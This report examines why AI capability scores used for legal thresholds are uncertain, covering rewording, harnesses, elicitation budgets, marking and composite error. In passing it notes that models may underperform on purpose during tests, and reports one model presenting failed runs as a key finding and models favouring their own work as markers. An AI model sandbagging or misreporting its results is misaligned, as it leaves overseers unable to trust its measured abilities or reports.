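Rewording a question can also change the answer. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, had a language model rewrite three tests and gave the old and new versions to 23 models. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, replacing words with synonyms lowered scores by 7.7 points on average, and rearranging sentences lowered them by 1.6. The order of the models on MMLU hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98 after the synonym changes. But a stable order does little to help a regulator with a fixed line, because a model's score can still cross it. GPT-OSS-120b fell from 86.1% with the original wording to 76.4% with the new one, which would take it below a line at 80%.

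Some of that loss probably comes from flaws in the rewriting. In one example from Kostić and colleagues, the answer "Hierarchy of needs", the established name of a theory in psychology, becomes "Ladder of necessities", which might make even a student who knew the theory hesitate.

In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) report a much wider range for eight smaller open models. They produced about 20 rewordings of each problem and had another model discard any that changed the right answer. Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original wording of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It solved 99.2% of the problems in at least one version, but only 38.2% in every version.

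The 38.2% counts only the questions Phi-4 got right every time, which is a much stricter standard than a single reworded test, as it was in *Humanity's First Exam*. Phi-4 would therefore not necessarily score 38% on such a test. The original wording did raise the stronger models' scores, though. Models that scored above 60% on the original had more right answers to lose through rewording than wrong answers to recover. A regulator commissioning a new version of a test should expect somewhat lower scores from such models, even if the new questions are no harder.

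Changes to the instructions and answer format seem to matter less, provided the scoring method can handle them. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried 12 sets of instructions with seven models. When they scored Gemma 2 on a set of science questions by comparing the probabilities it gave to each answer option, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the instructions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The same change in scoring raised the correlation between model rankings under different instructions from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open models.

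Mechanical marking can work well if it recognises equivalent answers. Hua and colleagues found that rankings were about equally stable under both marking methods on a mathematics test whose software did this. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 difficult science questions, and got average scores between 74% and 80%, a spread that chance could explain.

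These results are consistent with those of Kostić and colleagues, who changed the questions themselves. They suggest that, in a legal test, the official wording of each question needs more care than the instructions around it.

### Why more runs cannot remove this error

Repeating a test with the same harness does not remove the harness's effect on the score. If ARC Prize had run Astra a thousand times with the standard harness at maximum effort, the average would have estimated the model's true score with that harness, with a very small standard error. That average would probably still have been more than 30 points below the adapter score.

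More questions do not solve the problem either. Zhou and colleagues' formula for the variance of an average score, (B + W/R)/N, covers differences between questions and between runs. A simple extension adds a term for the harness:

variance = H/h + (B + W/R)/N

Here H is the variance of a model's score between the harnesses that the rule allows, and h is the number of harnesses tested. Suppose the standard deviation between allowed harnesses is 5 points, so H is 25, and the chance error on 100 questions is 4 points. Testing with one harness then gives a total standard error of √(25 + 16), or 6.4 points. With 10,000 questions the chance error falls to 0.4 points, but the total is still 5.0. Only testing with more harnesses reduces the error that comes from the choice of harness.

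In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) used nearly 30,000 runs of nine agent tests to calculate how reliably each test ranks models, on a scale where 1 means that the ranking reflects only lasting differences. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for fixed pairs of model and harness, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for models across harnesses. Adding an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise reliability across harnesses by at most 0.10, and on one web-browsing test only from 0.148 to 0.153.

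A harness that lowers every model's score equally doesn't change the ranking, but it can keep every model below a legal threshold. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were less reliable than rankings on every test.

Combining many tests in a composite reduces their independent errors but not an error they all share. If ten equally weighted domains each had an independent chance error of 5 points, the error in the composite score would be about 1.6 points. But if an unsuitable harness lowered every domain score by 5 points, the composite score would also be 5 points too low. Zhang and colleagues likewise argue that harness effects won't necessarily average out over enough benchmarks, because there is no reason to expect their average to be zero.

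### Writing the harness into the law

A statute can set H to zero by specifying one harness, with its version and settings, just as it can remove item-sampling error by specifying a list of questions. Two testers would then have much less to disagree about, but the score would describe only how the model performs with that software. The specified harness would also become outdated. OpenAI complained in July that a generic harness did not suit the way its models now work, and a harness written into law in 2026 could limit the performance of a model released in 2028 even more.

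Alternatively, the law could give a rule for choosing the harness. One version, based on Chollet's distinction, would require testers to use the general-purpose features the developer offers customers and would exclude software written for the test. Astra would then have scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, so the rule would also have to specify the reasoning effort if the line fell in that range. But this rule would let the developer shape part of the test. A company that wanted to stay below the line could delay a memory feature until after the test, so the law would have to require a new test whenever such a feature changed.

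A third approach is to test with several listed harnesses. Averaging the results would make little sense for Astra, whose scores of 62.7% and 99.9% average to 81.3%, which describes neither setup. Taking the highest score fits a law about dangerous abilities better, since someone who wants to misuse a model will choose the software that works best. But the highest of several measurements tends to be too high by chance. With two equally good harnesses and independent standard errors of 4 points, the higher score will exceed the true one by about 2 points on average, and legislators would have to allow for that when setting the threshold.

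## How much does a score depend on how hard the testers try?

A quick test can miss an ability that a model has. The model may reach its output limit halfway through a long task, or lack a tool that it could have used well. *Elicitation* is the work of removing such obstacles. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance on testing AI from an international network of governments, defines it as unlocking or enhancing a model's abilities after training, so that testers can measure them at the level that matters for their purpose. As part of this work, testers choose a good harness and decide how much computing to pay for, how many tries to allow and whether to give the model extra training.

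### Why the error runs mostly one way

If a model solves a hard problem without guessing, cheating or having seen the answer, it can solve that problem. A failure is harder to interpret because the cause may be the model or the test. More effort by the testers mostly turns failures into successes, so a measured score is closer to a lower bound than to a midpoint. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore treats a developer's capability evaluation as a lower bound, which the developer should publish along with the test conditions.

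A confidence interval doesn't show this because it extends equally far on both sides of the score. In the first example, a score of 78 had an interval from 74.1 to 81.9. If better testing would add from 0 to 10 points, the lower end of the range stays at 74.1, but the upper end moves to 91.9.

A score above a legal threshold therefore deserves more trust than a score below it. If the threshold is 80 and the standard error is 2, a score of 85 is good evidence that the model is above the threshold, and more effort from the testers would probably only strengthen that finding. A score of 75 has an interval entirely below the threshold, but it shows only that the model stays below 80 when testers try that hard.

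Effort can also push a score too high. If testers try 50 prompts on the same questions and report the best result, part of the gain is luck. NAAIMES calls tuning on the final test questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and keeping the rest unseen for the reported score. The reported score is then less precise because it rests on fewer questions. If testers keep back 25 of 100 questions, the standard error at a score of 80% rises from 4 points to 8, so a legal test that allows tuning needs more questions.

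### The computing budget

The simplest way to try harder is to raise the token budget, the total amount of text that a model may read and write during one task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured the effect on several tests. Its researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared the usual budgets with much larger ones for six models from OpenAI and Anthropic:

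| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

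The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. Scores on the software tests rose little, partly because their usual budgets were already millions of tokens. HealthBench scores hardly changed even with 600 times as many tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program, and little where feedback is weak.

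The token budget matters a great deal on security tasks, which offer plenty of feedback. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, estimates the strongest models' time horizons on such tasks, defined as the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14, which would take it past a legal threshold of 8 hours.

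Longer tasks need more tokens, so a token cap affects them first. AISI estimates that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work. One simulated attack on a computer network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

A single run at these budgets is affordable. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the security company Irregular, runs capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. The expense comes from running many tasks several times and from diminishing returns, because each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might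 reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 5 points per doubling, so the next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens per run.

More tokens do not always raise a score, even on long tasks. When METR raised the token budget for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, the model's measured time horizon barely changed.

### More than one try

Testers can also let a model try a task several times and count it as solved if any try succeeds. This is *best-of-k* scoring, where k is the number of tries. If each try succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

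1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 0.3 chance of solving a task on each independent try, and testers give it five tries and count any success, its chance of passing is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. A model that fails 70% of single tries would then score above a threshold of 80.

The formula assumes that the tries are independent and that p is the same for every question. Suppose a model averages 30% because it always solves 30 questions out of 100 and never solves the other 70. Its best-of-5 score is still 30%. If it always solves 20 questions, solves each of another 20 half the time and never solves the remaining 60, it also averages 30%, but its best-of-5 score is about 39%. In Zhou and colleagues' programming results, most problems came out the same way on all five runs, which suggests that real gains will often be well below the formula's.

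McFadyen and colleagues found the same on Humanity's Last Exam. One long try succeeded 41.7% of the time, while at least one of ten shorter tries succeeded 60.6% of the time. The formula predicts more than 99%, although the comparison isn't exact because each short try had a tenth of the long try's tokens. On FrontierMath the gain was just 2.8 points, and three of the newer models did slightly worse with ten short tries than with one long one.

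A user benefits from several tries only if someone can recognise the right answer. A programmer can test code by running it, but a person asking an expert question usually can't check the reply. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues also let models resubmit answers within a single run. Scores rose by 25.2 points when models received feedback on whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points without it. Even the smaller figure overstates the gain, because a run counted as correct if it included any right answer, even one that the model later replaced with a wrong one. Best-of-k scoring can therefore overstate what people could get from a model, and a law that uses it should limit it to tasks where users can check the answers.

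### Tools, examples and specialist work

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) lists other techniques, including better prompts, access to a command line or the internet, and several copies of a model that criticise one another's work. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as multiplying training computation by 5 to 20 would have. By that estimate, a well-elicited model trained with 10^24 operations could perform like one trained with up to 2 × 10^25, above the 10^25 threshold in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

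Tools can make a test more realistic but less reliable. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) points out that a security test without internet access leaves out a tool that real attackers have. But a model with internet access may find the answers online, so NAAIMES advises testers to switch off access unless the task needs it.

Worked examples in the prompt show a model what a good answer looks like. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, report that most of the best results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, came from elaborate set-ups such as 32 worked examples and the best of eight tries. The standard procedure they propose for regulators uses no worked examples.

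METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) shows how much a few weeks of specialist work can raise a score. It used KernelBench, a set of tasks in which a model speeds up kernels, the small programs that do AI's arithmetic on graphics chips. KernelBench's creators spent less than $1 per problem, and the best results from three models sped up the code by an average factor of 1.05. METR's staff spent about four engineer-weeks on the project and built a harness that tried each problem up to 300 times, starting new attempts from the better earlier ones. With the same three models, the average speedup rose to 1.81. METR had also removed flawed tasks and added new ones, but it attributes the difference mainly to the harness and the prompts. Results were still improving after 200 to 300 attempts.

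METR then gave GPT-4o extra training on 1,200 of the best solutions. On 14 new tasks, this closed almost all of the gap between GPT-4o and o3-mini, a newer and stronger model, though METR warns that the sample was small. Hofstätter et al. (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, also found that extra training could bring out abilities that prompting missed, and recommend it when testers have the necessary access. These experiments used older models. Current models may need less help to show what they can do, but it would be unwise to assume this without testing.

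### Who gains from a low score?

Developers have a reason to test their models well, because high scores attract customers. But if crossing a legal threshold is costly, the developer of a model near it has a reason to test poorly. It can keep the score down without falsifying anything by choosing a small token budget, allowing only one try and skipping the weeks of specialist work, all of which also save money.

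Hobbhahn and colleagues call this "strategic underelicitation". They wrote for the European Commission's research service about a rule similar to a composite bright line, which would use a weighted average of test scores to identify the most capable models under the EU's AI Act. They expect reputation to restrain developers, since customers may take a low score as a sign of a poor product. That restraint seems weak if a developer can give the regulator one score and advertise a higher one from a more generous test. A law could close this gap by counting the highest score the developer has published anywhere.

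Their other remedies are a detailed test procedure and a rule that if the regulator gets a substantially better result using the developer's stated methods, the regulator's result counts. This rule would catch a developer that carried out its stated methods badly, but not one that openly chose weak methods. Catching the second kind requires someone else to try stronger methods, and *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* argues that independent testers need the resources to do so. Models may also underperform on purpose during a test, so even an honest developer's score can be too low.

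### When is the effort enough?

A statute cannot require unlimited testing, so it needs a rule for when to stop. The clause on easy modification in the early summary of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act makes that rule harder to set, because a tester who stops too soon may miss the systems the clause is meant to cover.

A fixed budget is the easiest rule to follow and enforce. AISI keeps a cap of 2.5 million tokens on one set of security tasks, although it knows that the cap understates what models can do. Without the cap, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate or compare time horizons. The understatement matters little for a legal threshold if legislators set the threshold by testing a reference model in the same way, as Hobbhahn and colleagues propose, and if every model would gain equally from a larger budget. But newer models usually gain more. AISI found that progress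 over the past year looked about 60% faster with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A threshold based on human performance, like the AGI Score's 100, also has no reference model whose score would be understated too. A fixed budget is also hard to reconcile with the clause on easy modification, since few changes are easier than raising a token limit.

Testers could instead keep raising the budget until the score stops improving. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as nearly flat if the last doubling of the budget implies a gain of less than 1 point per tenfold increase, or less than 0.3 points from the doubling itself. On 100 tasks with five runs each, every run is worth 0.2 points, so two late successes instead of one would change the result from nearly flat to still rising. They use this cut-off only to describe their results, and a law would need one that depends less on luck.

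A flat curve also shows only that one kind of effort has stopped helping. On HealthBench, extra tokens added almost nothing, but the share of conversations with an above-median answer rose from 50% with one try to 78% with ten. On other tests, the curve may not flatten at any budget testers can afford. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a post by METR researchers, joelbkr recalls that they expected the curves on a set of machine-learning tasks to bend quickly, but with more data the curves kept rising. The post suggests stopping instead once the AI has cost more than a person would for the same task.

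AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes software that keeps running a test where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough. This saves money on repeat runs, but an underfunded test can still give a very precise score that is far too low.

The remaining option is for testers to match what outside users could achieve. AISI uses elicitation to model malicious users who differ in skill, expertise and computing power, and Gekker and colleagues note that testers can imitate such users' constraints by limiting time and attempts. This option fits the clause on easy modification best, because how easy a change is depends on who is making it. A statute could specify a user's budget and skill, then require testers to try every change that user could make. Those changes might include extra training, since METR trained GPT-4o through a service that OpenAI sold to customers.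 However, the 1,200 solutions METR used for training were much harder to get than access to the service, and a court would have to decide whether collecting them was part of the modification.

Outside users also get more out of a model over time. As the price of a token falls, the same money buys more tokens, so a model that was below the line at its release could cross it a year later without any change to the model. A developer that sells access can still monitor use and withdraw features then. If it has published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, it cannot take them back, so testers would have to allow for cheaper computing and better tools before release.

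## How much does a score depend on who marks the answers?

Software can mark a sum or a multiple-choice question, but two careful people can give the same essay, chart or spoken sentence different marks. *Scorer discretion* is the freedom a marker or testing body has to reach different scores from the same answers.

The AGI Score gives markers a great deal of discretion. It relies on task descriptions rather than a dataset or an automatic test, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people could reach different totals. They leave readers to decide whether a marker's judgment was reasonable. This is useful for research because developers can't easily train a model to beat a description. But if two markers reached different reasonable totals, a court would have to choose between them.

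### Whole points that depend on an opinion

Some parts of the score require little judgment from the marker. For example, a model earns 2 points for transcribing clear speech if its word error rate on a named set of recordings is below the human rate of 5.83%.

Writing is harder to mark. A model gets all 3 points for writing ability if its essays earn at least 4 out of 6 on prompts from the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study. If one examiner gives the essays a 4 and another gives them a 3, up to 3 points of the composite are in doubt. The model might not lose all three with the lower mark, because Hendrycks and colleagues treat a 4 as sufficient but not necessary. A marker could still award a point or two for good sentences and paragraphs, which also depends on the marker's judgment.

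Under Voice, a system earns 2 points for speech that sounds "natural and not robotic" and 1 point for conversation without "long delays or excessive interruptions". Hendrycks and colleagues don't specify how long a delay can be or how natural the speech must sound to earn the points.

Visual perception covers five skills, from recognising objects to spotting physically impossible events in a video. A model gets 2 points for one skill and 4 for all five, with no score in between. If a model has clearly mastered the four skills other than image captioning, the marker's judgement of its captions decides whether it gets 2 points or 4. The marker has examples to compare the captions with, but no pass mark.

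Writing, voice, and image and video generation are worth 9 points in total, and GPT-5 received 7. Its overall score for the same performances could have ranged from 50, if a marker gave no points for any of these, to 59, if the marker gave full marks. Few people would go to either extreme, but the range leaves out other judgments, such as whether a model's list of uses for a pencil is as long and original as one a typical well-educated adult would produce in a minute.

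The largest judgment call is in long-term memory storage, which is worth 10 points. The tester must start a new session, switch off external tools such as internet search, and then ask about material the model was given earlier. Many AI products now save notes about a user between conversations. A marker who counts those notes as part of the system might award several points, while one who counts them as an external tool would award none.

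Hendrycks and colleagues regard search tools and very long prompts as workarounds that hide a weakness. *A bad definition of AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes this, and more careful marking would not settle the disagreement. The post argues that a real AGI might use its strengths to make up for its weaknesses in this way, and so could score below 100.

### From 58 to 57

Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a total of 58 in their first release of October 2025 and 57 in the third version of the paper. The change comes from one entry in the summary table, working memory, which fell from 5 points to 4.

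GPT-5's detailed results in the first release already added up to 4: 2 points for text, none for sound, 1 for images and 1 for tasks that combine them. The revision therefore looks like the correction of a mistake, not a new opinion of GPT-5. If a law had set its threshold at 58, it would have applied to GPT-5 under the first score but not under the corrected one. A testing body could easily make the same kind of mistake, so it should have a second person add up the marks.

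A change of wording could also affect later marking. The overview in the first release describes general knowledge as familiar to "most members of society", while the later version refers to most well-educated people. GPT-5 has 9 points for general knowledge in both versions, but a marker who followed the later wording could expect more of the next model.

### How to measure agreement between markers

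*Inter-rater agreement* is the extent to which different markers give the same answer the same mark. The simplest measure is the percentage of answers on which two markers agree, but they will agree on some answers by chance. The data company Scale AI reports that the best agent in its test of real freelance projects completed 2.5% of them to an acceptable standard. Two markers who ignored the work and each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree on about 95% of the projects.

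*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which the markers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each awards a pass. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose markers A and B each pass 90 answers out of 100. They pass the same 84 and fail the same 4, so they agree on 88. By chance they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Kappa is (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.33, which is low even though they agree on 88% of the answers.

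Now suppose markers C and D mark 100 answers from another model. D passes every answer that C passes, and six more.

| | A and B | C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Answers on which they agree | 88 | 94 |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| First marker's total | 90 | 78 |
| Second marker's total | 90 | 84 |

Most researchers would be happy with markers C and D's kappa of 0.81, but with a legal line at 80, the choice between them decides whether the law applies. Markers A and B disagree twice as often as C and D, but their disagreements cancel out and their totals are the same. A regulator who asks only for a high kappa could miss this problem, and should also ask how far apart the markers' totals are.

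A longer test would not help, just as it would not help with a badly chosen harness. If D is generally more generous by 6 points in 100, the gap will still be about 6 points in 100 on a test of 10,000 answers.

Published agreement figures can use an even looser standard, counting marks one point apart as agreement. EdTech Chronicle's *CoGrader’s Texas STAAR AI Grader Scores Essays Within One Point of TEA* (2026) reports that an AI essay marker came within one point of the official mark on 98.3% of 1,764 written answers from Texas's state school tests. CoGrader, the company that sells the marker, ran the study.

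"Within one point" is a lenient standard on a short scale. On a scale from 0 to 5, a marker who gave every essay a 3 without reading it would be within one point whenever the official mark was 2, 3 or 4. The AGI Score's rule for essays depends on whether an essay gets a 3 or a 4, but this standard would count those two marks as agreement. A legal test requires knowing how often markers agree exactly, especially on answers near the pass mark.

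### AI models as markers

A composite with thousands of open-ended answers would be expensive to mark by hand, so testers often use a language model instead. This can make scores steadier. Hua and colleagues found that one model's score varied much less with the wording of the instructions when an AI judge marked the answers than when a mechanical method did.

A marker can be consistent and still give marks that are too high. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) describes a study in which language models gave students' essays higher marks than people did. The researchers concluded that the models could not be relied on to indicate student performance accurately. If a capability threshold is fixed, similarly generous marking could make the model being tested appear to have crossed it when it has not.

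Legislators could try to cancel the bias by having the same AI mark work by well-educated adults and using the average mark as the standard a model has to reach. This works only if the marker treats human and AI work alike. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that leading models preferred their own output to better human work. A marker with that preference would set the human standard too low and then mark the tested model too high, so the two errors would add up.

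Hong's evidence comes from one organisation's tasks, and the bias may be smaller on short exam answers. The evidence is still a good reason to bar a model from marking its own answers in a legal test. The ban should probably extend to other models from the same developer, because they may have similar preferences and the developer has an interest in the result. Human markers could also check a random sample of the AI's marks, along with every answer close to the pass mark.

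### When the answer key is wrong

Two markers who follow the same wrong answer key will agree perfectly, so kappa cannot reveal the mistake. Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), in *The black box of AI assessment*, separate reliability, which is the precision of a result, from validity, which is whether the result means what it is supposed to mean. In their example, different markers would agree on the scores in a ten-word spelling test, but those scores would be weak evidence of how well a child writes. Christodoulou and Wheadon run a company that sells AI-assisted marking, so they have a commercial interest in the subject, but the distinction is standard.

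In October 2026 Chandra and colleagues published *TheoPhysEval*, a test of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the final answers right. Several of those answers were first marked wrong, then corrected because the model had found errors in the human solutions. With 50 questions, each correction adds 2 percentage points to the score.

Automatic marking has the same weakness. SWE-bench Verified uses test programs to check whether a model's repairs to real software problems work. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the benchmark, OpenAI audited some of those programs and found that many rejected correct solutions. OpenAI said in February that the benchmark had lost its value, partly because of the faulty tests and partly because models had seen some of the problems in training.

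Wrong answer keys lower the scores of the best models most. Let p be the share of questions that a model answers correctly and e the share with a wrong key. If the wrong keys are spread evenly and the model never matches one, its measured score is p(1 − e). With 5% of the keys wrong, a model with a true score of 84 gets 79.8 and falls below a threshold of 80, while one with a true score of 40 loses only 2 points. A perfect model can't score above 95. Marking errors can also raise scores, since a test program with too few checks will accept faulty repairs.

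It is hard to tell how common flawed benchmarks are. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI had recently rated one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and lacked the information to judge four others. The flaws may not all be wrong answer keys, but a composite of many benchmarks would probably include some flawed ones unless somebody audited them first. The hardest questions deserve the most attention, because experts make more mistakes on them and few people can check the answers.

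### Two models that tie on one scale and not on another

Epoch AI has tried marking AI work the way it judges its own employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a set of tasks from the group's daily work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In October the set had 11 tasks, and Epoch AI gave them to six models. The score is the share of items the work meets on a *rubric*, a written list of what good work must contain. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model.

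Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues stress that this is still a failing score, because Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of that work if an employee had submitted it.

One of their examples shows how much can depend on the marker's knowledge. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models with too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A marker with a checklist might have ticked off "ran the experiment" and "reported a finding", but recognizing that the finding was worthless required understanding the experiment.

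In November, Hong tested newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks. A law with a threshold of 75% on the hand-marked tasks would cover Fable 5.2 but not GPT-6.2 Astra, while a threshold on the index would usually cover both or neither.

Marking can't account for the whole 17-point gap, because the tasks also differed. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 professional tasks in fields from chip design to law. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, though they judged it poor at software engineering. To find out how much of the gap is due to the markers, a second team would have to mark the same work without seeing Epoch AI's marks.

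Whoever runs a test also decides which tasks stay in it. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart in one try most of the time. Dropping such a task makes sense if the aim is to track what AI cannot yet do, but it lowers every later average. Adding one task with a score of 100% to 11 tasks that average 65% would raise the average to about 68%. A law based on such a test would need either a fixed list of tasks or a threshold that is recalculated whenever the list changes.

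The rule for combining the marks matters too. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You* describes a study by Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, that used 322 jobs people had already completed for paying clients. Expert freelancers wrote between 5 and 20 criteria for each job. A model completed a job only if its work met every criterion the freelancers had labelled critical or important.

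This all-or-nothing rule magnifies small marking errors. Suppose a job has ten required criteria, a model meets all of them, and the marker has an independent 2% chance of wrongly failing each one. The chance of at least one wrong fail is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%, so the marker would fail nearly a fifth of the jobs the model had done properly. If the score were instead the share of criteria met, the same mistakes would lower it by 2 percentage points on average. A law about AI that can replace workers may still need the strict rule, but would then require much more careful marking.

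### What better marking can remove

Written rules remove the disagreement that arises when markers interpret a task differently. If the AGI Score's conversation test set a limit in seconds instead of referring to "long delays", two people with stopwatches would nearly always agree. But a model could stay within the limit and still be tiresome to talk to.

Reference work can help markers judge answers that can't be checked numerically. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes one test in which raters compare the model's work with a freelancer's, and another that uses a rubric. Both give markers more to go on than a personal standard. In an earlier trial, described in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher counted a task as done only if the result was good enough "for me to want to use it in practice". That is a fair test of one person's job, but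 a colleague with lower standards would have reported a higher score.

Even with rules, markers have to use a good deal of judgment. Scale AI analysed hundreds of failed freelance submissions from an earlier generation of agents. About 36% included incomplete or malformed work, such as missing files, which anyone can check. In about 46%, the quality was below what a client would accept. If those shares held for the best agent too, a marker who accepted all the low-quality work would have raised its success rate from 2.5% to as much as 47%. Most of that work was presumably bad by anyone's standard, but whether an agent crossed a legal threshold would depend on how markers judged the rest.

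In *blind double marking*, two people mark each answer separately, without knowing which model produced it or what mark the other gave. They shouldn't know the running total either. If a marker knows that a model has 79 points, that the threshold is 80 and that the last item, a voice recording, is worth 2, the marker is deciding whether the law applies rather than judging the recording. Blinding isn't perfect, because experienced markers may recognise a model's style. Mixing in answers written by people would make this harder, and would also show whether markers hold people and models to the same standard.

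Averaging two markers' scores reduces the effect of one marker being unusually strict or generous. If the standard deviation between markers' totals is 3 points, the average of two independent markers has a standard error of 2.1 points from this source, and reducing that to 1 point takes nine markers. This assumes that the testing body draws its markers from the whole range of people the law would accept and doesn't train them all to be strict.

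A third marker can settle disputes with little extra work when the cause is carelessness. Suppose each marker has an independent 10% chance of a slip on a pass-or-fail answer. If a third person decides whenever the first two disagree, the final mark is wrong 2.8% of the time, compared with 10% for a single marker, and the third person marks only 18% of the answers.

The same procedure doesn't help when competent people really differ about quality. If half of all qualified listeners think a voice sounds natural, the third marker is as likely to pass it as to fail it, yet the record will show a firm pass or fail. Because the true score is defined as an average over all acceptable markers, the voice has earned 1 of the 2 points. A panel could report this by averaging its members' marks, but that would depart from the AGI Score's all-or-nothing rule. At the least, the testing body should publish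 how often the first two markers disagreed and how many points those answers were worth.

Publishing the questions, answers and marks lets outsiders find errors in the answer key and careless marking, which a second marker using the same key might miss. But it also lets developers train on the questions. Hendrycks and colleagues keep both sets of the AGI Score's induction puzzles, worth 4 points, private, so outsiders cannot check them. A testing body could let a few outside experts check each set of questions in confidence, then publish it after its last use.

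Those experts should check a random sample of the marks, including answers that received full credit. A review that covers only the answers marked wrong can raise a score but never lower it. A developer trying to stay below a legal threshold would dispute only the answers marked right. Who appoints the experts and hears those disputes is a separate question about who should bear the uncertainty.

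These safeguards can't settle whether saved notes count as memory, or whether a system that reaches the right result through a workaround has the ability being tested. Those questions are about what the law is meant to cover. Legislators need to answer them in the statute before anyone runs the test, because afterwards each side will know which answer puts the model above the threshold.

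## How wide is the total uncertainty around a composite score?

Errors from reruns, questions, harnesses, testing effort and marking all affect the composite score. Their total depends on how large each error is and whether it shifts several domain scores in the same direction.

### Adding ten domains together

Suppose a composite has ten domains worth 10 points each, like the AGI Score, and every domain score has a standard error of 0.5 points. If the errors are independent, some domain scores will be too high and others too low, so much of the error cancels. The variances add up to 10 × 0.5² = 2.5, so the composite's standard error is √2.5, or about 1.6 points.

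Errors that tend to go the same way cancel less. Their *correlation* is 0 if knowing one error says nothing about another, and 1 if they always move together. For n domains with the same standard error s and the same correlation r between every pair, the formula is

total standard error = s × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × r))

With a correlation of 0.5, the total uncertainty is 0.5 × √(10 × 5.5), or 3.7 points. The 95% interval then extends 7.3 points on each side of the score, compared with 3.1 points for independent errors.

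A correlation of 0.5 would arise if half the error variance in each domain came from something they all share, such as one harness or one lenient marker. The shared error is about 0.35 points per domain, which adds up to 3.5 points across ten domains. The independent error is also about 0.35 points per domain, but it partly cancels, leaving only 1.1 points in total. Splitting the same 100 points among a thousand small domains would nearly eliminate the independent error but leave the shared error at 3.5 points.

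The 0.5 is an assumption. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, but that figure can't substitute for the 0.5. It means that models which do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, and it gives no information about the errors in measuring their abilities.

More data can make an interval less trustworthy when the errors are shared. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports simulations in which the usual 95% intervals contained the true score less often as the number of questions grew. Extra questions narrowed the interval but did not reduce the errors from prompts and AI markers. In two applications to real data, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so the full error was roughly two to three times the reported one.

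### A worked error budget

Independent errors from different sources combine like independent domain errors, so the total is the square root of the sum of their squares. In *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a reasoning test with 37 questions, reruns contributed 0.08 to the standard error of a model's score and the choice of questions contributed 0.15, for a total of √(0.08² + 0.15²), or 0.17.

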